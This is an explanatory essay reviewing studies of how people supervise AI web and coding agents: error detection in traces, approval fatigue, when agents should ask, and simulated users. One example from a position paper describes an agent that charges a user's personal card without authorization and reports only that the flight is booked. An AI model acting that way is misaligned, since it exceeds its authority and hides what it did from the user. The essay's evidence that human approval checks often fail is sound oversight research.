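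Users of a reliable agent would see far fewer errors than participants in the coding study did, and research in other settings suggests they would miss a larger share of those errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error when a system fails only once in 10 million hours.

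The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

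This pattern suggests that people had changed their threshold for reporting a target. At a threshold of 0.77, the supervisor in the earlier example detected 40% of faulty bookings and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. If she kept the same sensitivity but raised her threshold to 1.2 because faults had become rare, she would detect about 25% of faulty bookings and wrongly flag about 4% of correct ones.

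Raising the threshold can be reasonable. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the supervisor's original threshold lowered final success to 94.5%. With the higher threshold, final success would be about 95%, the same as without a supervisor. But if a missed fault is far worse than a false alarm, she should remain suspicious even when faults are rare.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote among seven students usually reduced errors, but increased misses when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. If three independent reviewers each have a probability $p$ of catching a fault, the majority catches it with probability

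$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each reviewer detects a fault with probability $p$, a majority of three independent reviewers is less likely to detect it than one reviewer whenever $p$ is below 0.5. At the students' average detection rate of 48.9%, a majority of three would catch 48.4% of faults, slightly fewer than one reviewer, and the company would have to pay three people. Stopping the agent whenever any one reviewer objects would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

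Fewer errors can get through in total even when a supervisor misses a larger share of them. If an agent's fault rate falls from 20% to 5% while the share its supervisor misses rises from 60% to 75%, undetected faults fall from 12 to fewer than 4 in every 100 bookings. The improvement could disappear if people used the agent much more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half.

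People also have less reason to check when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose checking a booking takes effort worth €1 and catches 40% of faults. If one booking in five is faulty, checking is worthwhile when catching a fault saves at least €12.50. If one in 100 is faulty, catching a fault has to save at least €250. Approving a cheap room without looking may then be sensible, but the user would need to know the agent's fault rate to decide this.

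None of these studies varied an agent's error rate while people supervised it, so the size of the effect for web agents is unknown. A cell image is much quicker to judge than a booking and has a definite answer. Researchers could test the effect by varying the proportion of faulty bookings and recording what people check and what they miss.

Some remedies are meant to keep people in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that users regularly do the task without AI, rotate between tasks and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. It also suggests monitoring for careless approvals and removing incentives to approve by default.

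Epping and colleagues tested a more specific remedy with workers on a medical image-labelling platform. Only 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells, but workers also received feedback on separate images with known answers. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when 20% did. Users of agents could likewise practise on old runs with known faults. Bainbridge warned against making the automated system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Practising on old runs would avoid that problem, but few people will want to train before giving an agent a task such as booking a hotel room.

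## Does showing more of the agent's work help people find errors?

Few people will train to check an agent, so designers have tried to make its errors easier to see. Most products display a trace, on the assumption that a user who can read it can verify the result. This works only if the trace contains evidence of the error and the user finds and understands that evidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this assumption in three studies of 12 people each, using runs of the research agent Magentic-UI.

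### What people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could read everything it recorded, but many of the results were still wrong.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

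In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed the trace when it wrongly listed three items as added. The basket contained only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen, and a list of completed actions does not show a missing step.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

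### How hidden assumptions changed the aquarium answer

The aquarium task asked how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. The saving is

$$4(2a + y + t) - m$$

where $a$, $y$ and $t$ are the daily prices for an adult, the older child and the toddler, and $m$ is the total cost of the passes. In six runs the agent could not find the older child's price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got to the correct answer.

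Any error in the price of the older child's ticket is multiplied by four. Suppose an adult ticket costs 35 dollars, the older child's costs 25, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost 300 in total, so the family saves 80 dollars by buying passes. If the agent guesses 15 dollars for the older child, it will report a saving of 40 dollars. That figure looks just as plausible, and a user who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

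Correct prices would not have been enough to answer the question either, because the aquarium's prices varied by day and were different for Washington residents. In the invented example, if adult tickets cost 45 dollars at weekends, a family visiting only at weekends saves 160 dollars. If residents get 5 dollars off each paid ticket, a local family visiting on weekdays saves only 20 dollars.

Three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted default assumptions like this as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter standard could have produced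 more failures.

The agent's assumptions also seemed to depend on the website's layout. The aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed the user was not a resident. It consistently assumed the user was a resident on the website of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page.

### Three shorter displays

In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished run. The full trace remained available alongside each summary.

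| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification display had the best results, with participants recognising wrong answers in about 15 of 23 cases, compared with 9 of 23 for the flowchart. They also accepted every correct answer, so general suspicion can't explain the results. However, each display had its own tasks, and only two per display had wrong answers, so one unusually easy task could account for most of the difference.

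Participants also took longest with the specification and consulted the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation display. On average, they ranked the full trace the most useful for checking and the least pleasant to use. The study did not test the full trace by itself, so it can't show whether any summary was an improvement over the trace alone.

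### Testing a combined display

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if this was unknown. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took participants to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

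| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

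Hedges' $g$ expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence. For two separate groups it is

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\nu - 1}\right)\frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

where the $M$s are the averages, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $\nu$ is the number of observations minus two. The term in brackets corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the combined display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For overall accuracy, the researchers used a variant that takes account of each person having used both displays.

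The difference in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The published percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The combined display therefore did not help them find more errors, and the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting correct answers. With so few judgements, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm, since the 95% Wilson interval for 13 out of 24 is about 35% to 72%. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the displays.

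The evidence that people found errors faster is weak. The interval for that effect includes zero, and the comparison covers only the errors people caught, which may have involved different people and tasks for each display. Across all answers, participants were only about 12 seconds faster. The intervals for caught and missed errors are probably too narrow, because they treat several judgements by one person as independent.

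The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the combined display, they were about equally sure in both cases. The interval for this change only just excludes zero, but if the effect is real, users of the combined display would have less reason to recheck the wrong answers they accept. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues also found high confidence in missed errors.

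### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, such as visiting the aquarium's website, looking up the prices and multiplying by four, and still read the wrong price. A flowchart of the main steps can look the same whether or not the run was correct, which may be why people did worst with the flowchart.

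Visible evidence can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. One participant did so because the display gave evidence for every criterion they could think of. In the combined display, even a false claim in the agent's trace got a green tick. The researchers suggest that such prominent ticks may have made people too confident.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred records of observable actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that researchers need to know what is in such summaries before asking how people read them.

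Hiding the agent's process causes other problems. People use the order of the steps to work out how far an error has spread, and they become suspicious when the agent does something they would not have done. One participant said that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, but that this was hard to judge because the citation display reversed the order. Another found the context "very torn apart" in the specification display.

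*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that divided answers about research papers into claims and evidence, and found that the interface's rigid cards restricted how participants checked the answers. Mittal and colleagues suggest organising an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals instead of chronologically. This might keep the connection between steps while reducing the amount to read, but they have not tested it.

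More detail is useful only if people can keep up with it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Even a detailed trace shows little of what the agent did not do. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know which sources the agent had ignored, what it had failed to find and what alternatives it had. In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The traveller to Porto would have the same difficulty, because her agent's trace could show that it sorted by price, chose a room and paid, but not which guest reviews it never opened. A list of assumptions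 could warn her that the agent had not considered noise, but only if the software had identified noise as something that might matter.

### When the user's idea of a correct answer changes

Users may also change their minds about what counts as correct. In the first study, some participants added menu items after seeing what the restaurant offered, and others asked for the results in a different format. One wanted a comparison of several sellers after the agent had trouble with the main restaurant's website. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

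These participants had learned what was available or decided that a complete answer was not worth the extra effort, so they were not necessarily being careless. In the third study, three participants disagreed with assumptions behind the answers and would have changed them if doing the task for themselves.

A checklist written at the start can be out of date by the end, in which case green ticks would confirm a result the user no longer wants. Several participants asked to be able to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the changes. The researchers expect that people will still need to review results as models improve, because even a more accurate agent won't have been told about a preference the user has only just discovered.

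### A proposal for making success inspectable

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, treat this as a problem of interaction design. Like McKinlay and colleagues, they see alignment as a continuing process, and they propose five principles for agents:

- **Specification:** the user and the agent establish what the user wants. Asked for an "affordable and convenient" flight, the agent might propose a price limit and departure times for the user to correct.
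- **Process:** the agent acts, asks, defers or pauses in ways that respect the limits of its authority.
- **Evaluation:** the user can see whether the agent succeeded.
- **Adaptation:** the agent carries suitable preferences into later tasks, and the user can revise them.
- **Recalibration:** the user's trust and expectations come to match what the agent can really do.

Evaluation is the principle most directly relevant to traces. Long and Chilton call its aim "success inspectability", meaning that users can compare the outcome with what they intended and act on any mismatch. In their example, "Your flight is confirmed" shows only that a booking exists. A better message would include the price and the fact that the flight lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline, with buttons to find an earlier flight or view the cancellation terms.

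This is shorter than a trace and directs attention to the user's own requirements, but it depends on the agent checking those requirements properly. An agent that misread the arrival time could report that the flight met the deadline, and the clear message might make the user more confident in the mistake.

In another of their examples, an agent finds that the company payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card instead and reports only that the flight is booked. The user could discover the change of card by reading a full trace. A short report would include it only if the software identified it as something the user would want to know.

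*SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no tests with users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar idea with their combined display, which connected the answer to the user's requirements, but people caught no more errors with it. That display had no buttons for correcting the result, so the study did not test all of *SPEAR*'s proposal.

### Displays that improved accuracy

Some later trials have had better results. Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and links each step to its details. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five using VibeTrace and five using an ordinary log. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

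This is good evidence that a diagram can help people understand a trace. Supervising an agent is harder, though, because nobody gives the supervisor a question or a set of possible answers. Participants answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it, so they knew from some of the questions that there was an error to find. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, which makes a rejected command easy to spot, but a silent error, such as a guessed ticket price, would not be marked.

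In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. The students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text, and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive displays. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because students could not find it simply by rejecting every solution. They identified it 66% of the time with plain text and 85% with an interactive diagram. But the students had all the information they needed in front of them, whereas the evidence against a web agent's answer may be on a page the agent never visited.

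Faster reading does not always lead to better results. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs 38% faster with a new interface than with an existing dashboard. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 participants found slightly more problems per session with an interface that let them inspect and redirect the agent's work than with the ordinary interface (2.12 versus 1.75), but their success rate was almost the same (53% versus 50%).

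Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, reported a much larger difference in data-analysis tasks. Fifteen people each did two tasks with one of three interfaces. They succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with raw logs, and in 9 of 10 with each of the two interfaces that organised the logs into layers. Both layered interfaces also warned users about suspicious steps, so the study can't separate the effect of the layers from that of the warnings. All seven failures came in attempts that used the full 30 minutes, so the layered interfaces may mainly have helped people finish in time, rather than recognise wrong results.

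The warnings worked less well for hidden assumptions. The most common type, at 56%, concerned unverified assumptions about how the data were organised. Participants asked the agent to revise its work seven times after warnings about its methods, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, but only twice after warnings about the meaning or organisation of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on a warning when it comes with a clear fix, and tend not to when they would need to know more about the subject. Web users may find it easier to act on some of these warnings, since a family buying aquarium passes, for example, knows whether it lives in Washington.

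## When do users step in, and when should an agent stop and ask?

A user who notices a problem still has to act before the agent finishes. Users intervene when they pause, correct, redirect or take over from an agent, and the agent can invite this by stopping to ask. An agent that asks too rarely may spend money on something its user doesn't want, but if it asks too often, the user may learn to click "Allow" without reading. Designers therefore need to know when users step in unprompted and which decisions the agent should ask about.

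### A record of 400 web tasks

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a dataset called CowCorpus from 20 people, who each did 20 tasks with a web agent. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, came from an existing benchmark and were the same for everyone. Participants chose the other ten themselves.

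They used CowPilot, a browser extension that ran on GPT-4o. CowPilot highlights each action it proposes, such as a click, before carrying it out. The user can let it go ahead, pause it or take over the browser, and can later hand control back. The software logged every action and who took it.

The paper counts 4,224 actions, 2,748 by the agent and 1,476 by people. But it also reports averages of 1.6 human actions per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task, which would add up to only about 500 human actions. People therefore took either about a third of the actions or about a sixth, depending on which figures are right.

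Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. The first was that the agent made errors, such as clicking the wrong thing, acting too early or repeating a useless action until someone stopped it. The second was that the agent's choices didn't match their preferences. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100, but often the user had left something out. People who asked for toothpaste didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. The third was that the agent couldn't get through some pages because it failed to work a drop-down menu or pass a CAPTCHA. Some people also took over before the agent could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

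A more capable agent should need less help with errors and difficult pages, but it still wouldn't know which toothpaste to buy.

The CowCorpus participants were aged 20 to 30 and already knew about agents. They could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may leave out some of the worst runs. About 58% of the free-choice tasks were searches for information and under 5% involved shopping or booking, so the dataset is weak evidence of when people stop an agent from spending their money.

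### Four styles of supervision

Huq and colleagues calculated how often each participant stepped in, how many actions they took relative to the agent, how far into the task they acted, and how often they gave control back. The researchers then used k-means clustering to sort the 20 participants into four groups.

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent finished most tasks alone |
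| Hands-on | Often, with many actions | Fairly late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They made a brief correction and handed control back |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They usually kept control and finished the task |

These styles are convenient descriptions and may not be natural types. The method produces as many groups as researchers ask for, and dividing 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. The hands-off style is also ambiguous, because people who did nothing may have been watching closely or not at all.

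### Predicting the next intervention

Huq and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user was about to step in. The models received the actions so far, a screenshot and outline of the page, and a description of the agent's proposed next action. They answered either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers trained them on 1,247 steps, using what people had done as the right answer, and tested them on 251 others. The data excluded the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict.

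People had stepped in at 37 of the 251 test steps. The published rates correspond to the following counts:

| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions predicted (of 37) | Needless requests (at 214 other steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 37 | 214 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no special training | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 34 | 187 |
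| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |

The paper's summary reports a 61.4–63.4% improvement in accuracy, but these are the percentage points that two models gained from training. Gemma 27B went from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the smaller LLaVA 8B from 18.3% to 81.7%. Before training, Gemma would have interrupted at almost every step. LLaVA's rates imply that it gave neither of the two permitted answers on at least 29 steps, so some of its gain may have come from learning to give a permitted answer. A program that never asked anything would also have scored 85.3%, the same as the trained Gemma.

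However, the accuracy figures don't show how much training improved the model's sensitivity, the $d'$ used earlier for human supervisors. It rises from about 0.2 for the untrained Gemma to about 1.0 for the trained one, compared with 0.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Training made the model much better at telling the two kinds of step apart, but also gave it a very high threshold for asking. It missed 29 of the 37 interventions, a detection rate of about 22% (95% Wilson interval about 11% to 37%).

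The researchers also scored timing, since a question that comes two steps early is better than one that comes ten steps early. Their Perfect Timing Score is

$$\text{PTS} = \frac{\sigma\left(I - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\right)}{\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the model asked at the step where the user stepped in and 0 if it didn't, and each $d_i$ is the number of steps by which an earlier, needless request came too soon. A model that asks only at the right step scores 1. If it also asked two steps too soon, it scores $\sigma(0.2)/\sigma(1)$, or about 0.75. The trained Gemma averaged 0.303, barely ahead of Claude's 0.293, and always asking scored 0.151. The paper gives never asking a score of 0, but the formula would give it 0.68, so the researchers must have applied a further rule.

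Even a better predictor would learn when people did step in, not when they should have. If users overlook silent errors, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to continue past those errors too. The traveller to Porto would not have stopped Agent A from booking the room above the bar, so her log would have contained no intervention at that step.

### What the 26.5% rise in usefulness compares

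Huq and colleagues added their predictor to CowPilot to create PlowPilot, which asks the user to step in only when the model predicts that an intervention is likely. They invited all 20 participants back, and four took part in the study that produced the 26.5% figure. Each did ten standard tasks and ten of their own with a predictor chosen for their style of supervision, then answered six questions on a seven-point scale. The questions covered how much of the work they had done themselves, whether the effort was justified, whether intervening reduced the benefit of automation, their sense of control, the agent's fit with their preferences, and speed.

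Participants' average rating of PlowPilot was 26.5% higher than their rating of CowPilot in the first session. "Usefulness" here is an average of six opinions from four people. Everyone used PlowPilot second, after practising with a similar tool, and people who return for another session may be unusually keen on it. The participants also agreed that PlowPilot avoided interrupting them unnecessarily (5.75 out of 7). That is encouraging, but an agent that asks less can feel better to use while getting more bookings wrong, and ratings can't rule this out.

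### How developers divide up the work of oversight

Users can supervise an agent before it starts, as well as by watching and interrupting it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Much of the oversight the developers described took place before the agent started.

Some developers set limits in advance by listing things the agent must never delete, or by keeping a file of standing instructions that they continually improved. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

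Developers also planned with the agent, agreeing on a design or splitting a large job into pieces they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave everything to the agent, because it made a technical decision, forgot it and made a different one hours later. They found it hard to judge how much to explain. They didn't always know in advance what the agent would misunderstand, and past a certain point explaining the job took more effort than the agent saved.

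Participants rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable. One developer said that redirecting it didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

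Developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. They found this hard because they hadn't written the code, and because every fix might change something else and require another review. They took shortcuts, such as treating the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or trusting the agent most in the areas they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, an assumption that also misled several participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

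Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. The four forms of oversight are still useful, and they show why shopping is different. Developers can leave most of their checking until the end because they can throw away bad code before anyone uses it. A traveller can't get her money back if she reviews a non-refundable booking after the agent has paid, so she has to check the plan or step in just before the payment.

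### Planning, takeover and approval in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the research agent used in the studies of traces, offers all of these opportunities in one interface. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain that the agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the plan directly or by sending a message, and the agent starts work only after the user accepts it.

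Planning first is meant to save effort, since a misunderstanding is easier to correct before an agent has spent an hour acting on it. It also lets users contribute what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon, and a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change that step.

While the agent works, the user can pause it, use its browser and then let it resume. In one example, an employee takes over to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agent then asks them to enter their payment details and approve the booking. It asks for approval only for high-stakes actions.

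The agent can also ask for help with ordinary steps. Its lead component can assign part of the plan to the user, whom it treats as another member of a team of agents. A short written description specifies when it should do so. Mozannar and colleagues wanted as few interruptions as possible, so the description allows questions and requests for help only after the other agents have failed. They chose this wording by trying the system out, because no data existed on the right moments to interrupt.

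That rule suits an agent stuck on a broken page, but it helps the traveller much less because Agent A never failed at anything. Unless the agent recognised at the start that her request was unclear, it would contact her only when it was ready to pay.

Mozannar and colleagues ran the system alone on benchmarks of web and research tasks, paired it with simulated users on one of them (GAIA), conducted qualitative studies with real users, and tested its safety and security. They suggest that simulated users could help to choose when the agent should interrupt. Benchmark runs without a user can't test that choice, and simulated users don't get bored with being asked. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, real users had all of these controls, but most of their aquarium calculations were still wrong.

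Helping to write a plan may also give people too much faith in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent planned the steps and then carried them out in a simulated environment, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agents could work well if the plan was good and users got involved where necessary during execution. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible. Joint planning is therefore a poor substitute for a check before payment. The traveller could approve "search, sort by price, book the best room" without realising that the agent would take "best" to mean cheapest.

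### When is a question worth asking?

An agent could decide whether to ask by comparing expected costs. Let $p$ be the chance that its choice is wrong for this user, $L$ the loss if nobody corrects it, and $c$ the cost of interrupting her, in time and lost concentration. If she would always spot a wrong choice once asked, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose an interruption costs the traveller the equivalent of €1. The agent is about to apply a filter for rooms in the city centre, and there is a 30% chance she doesn't want it. She could remove the filter in a few seconds, which would cost her perhaps €0.50. The expected loss is $0.30 \times 0.50 = €0.15$, less than the €1 interruption, so the agent should go ahead. Even if she were certain not to want the filter, the €0.50 cost of removing it would still be less than the cost of being asked.

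Next, the agent is about to pay €148 for a non-refundable room, and there is a 10% chance that she won't need it. The expected loss is €14.80, so the agent should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of a wrong choice exceeds $1/148$, or about 0.7%.

The filter does little harm only if the user notices it. If it removes the quiet rooms without her knowing, she ends up with a bad booking. An agent that doesn't ask about the filter should therefore mention it when asking about the payment.

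People also miss some wrong choices when asked. If the user spots a wrong choice with probability $h$, the rule becomes $phL > c$, ignoring the right choices she might refuse. If she catches 40% of wrong choices, like the supervisor in the earlier example, the payment request is worth $0.10 \times 0.40 \times 148 = €5.92$, still well above its cost. If she catches only 5%, it is worth €0.74, and the agent might as well not ask.

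This is another reason to skip the question about the filter. Suppose a run of trivial questions made the traveller less attentive and cut her chance of spotting a bad payment from 40% to 20%. The payment request would then be worth €2.96 less, and the trivial questions would also have taken up her time.

### When the agent misjudges its user

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of $p$, which may be badly wrong. Suppose Agent A estimates a 0.3% chance that the traveller would reject the room, because the room is cheap, available and within her limit. It calculates an expected loss of €0.44 and pays without asking. If the real chance is 40%, the expected loss is €59.20. The agent is overconfident because it lacks the information that her interview may move and that she sleeps badly, and it would have asked if it had that information.

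The estimate of $L$ has the same weakness. A traveller with firm plans loses little from a non-refundable rate. One whose interview is uncertain could lose the whole €148, and a sleepless night before the interview might matter more to her than the price of the room. A single overestimate does less harm, but an agent that keeps overestimating $p$ will ask so often that she stops reading its questions.

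Past behaviour can improve the estimates only for problems that users noticed and acted on. Even for those problems, the best predictor in Huq and colleagues' study missed most interventions.

For large, irreversible payments, requiring an agent to always ask seems safer than letting it calculate whether to ask. No agent can reliably tell a 0.3% chance of error from a 3% chance with a user it barely knows, and for a €148 room the decision depends on that difference. The request should also contain something the user can judge. "Pay €148, non-refundable, without having read the guest reviews?" would let her supply the facts that the agent lacks.

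### What a high approval rate shows

In early 2026, Anthropic studied usage logs from its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual.

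Growing trust may explain only part of the change. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but taken a while to change the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. An interruption rate counts only the problems users reacted to, so it can't show whether experienced users miss more or fewer problems.

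Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, though it adds that most requests are probably safe. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a supervisor who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 at random and, on average, lets 29 of the harmful ones through. A high approval rate therefore shows that asking for approval rarely stops the agent, but to learn whether people are reading the requests, researchers also need to know which ones deserved a refusal.

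Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. They may read plans more carefully than single commands because plans come up less often and leave more to decide. Plans may also be wrong more often, and rejecting one can be an ordinary way of asking for changes. The difference in rejection rates is a reason to test whether people catch more mistakes at the planning stage.

To test whether people pay attention to individual approval requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to examine requests less carefully as they accumulate.

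Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Unless the company placed the dangerous command at random, the fall to 5% may also partly reflect which testers remained, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, missing a clearly dangerous command more than 86% of the time is a poor result for a safeguard. Users could find it even harder to refuse a request to pay for an unsuitable hotel room, because nothing in it looks dangerous.

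## Can simulated users stand in for human participants?

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to learn how often people refuse a dangerous command. Few developers can repeat a study like that for every version of an agent, so many use simulated users, which are language models that play the part of the user. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may update AI products weekly or even daily, while a study with people takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse. A simulated user costs little, is available at once and can repeat a task as often as researchers want.

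These advantages are useful only if an agent's results with simulated users predict its results with people. Two studies tested this by giving people and simulators the same tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each gives a simulated customer a goal in plain language. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the shop's policies and a set of tools for searching and changing a database of orders, and must find out the rest by talking to the customer.

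When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the task required, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right.

Customers in τ-bench talk to the agent but don't watch it work. The benchmark can therefore show whether simulators converse like people, but it provides little evidence about how people supervise an agent in a browser.

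### How closely do simulators resemble people?

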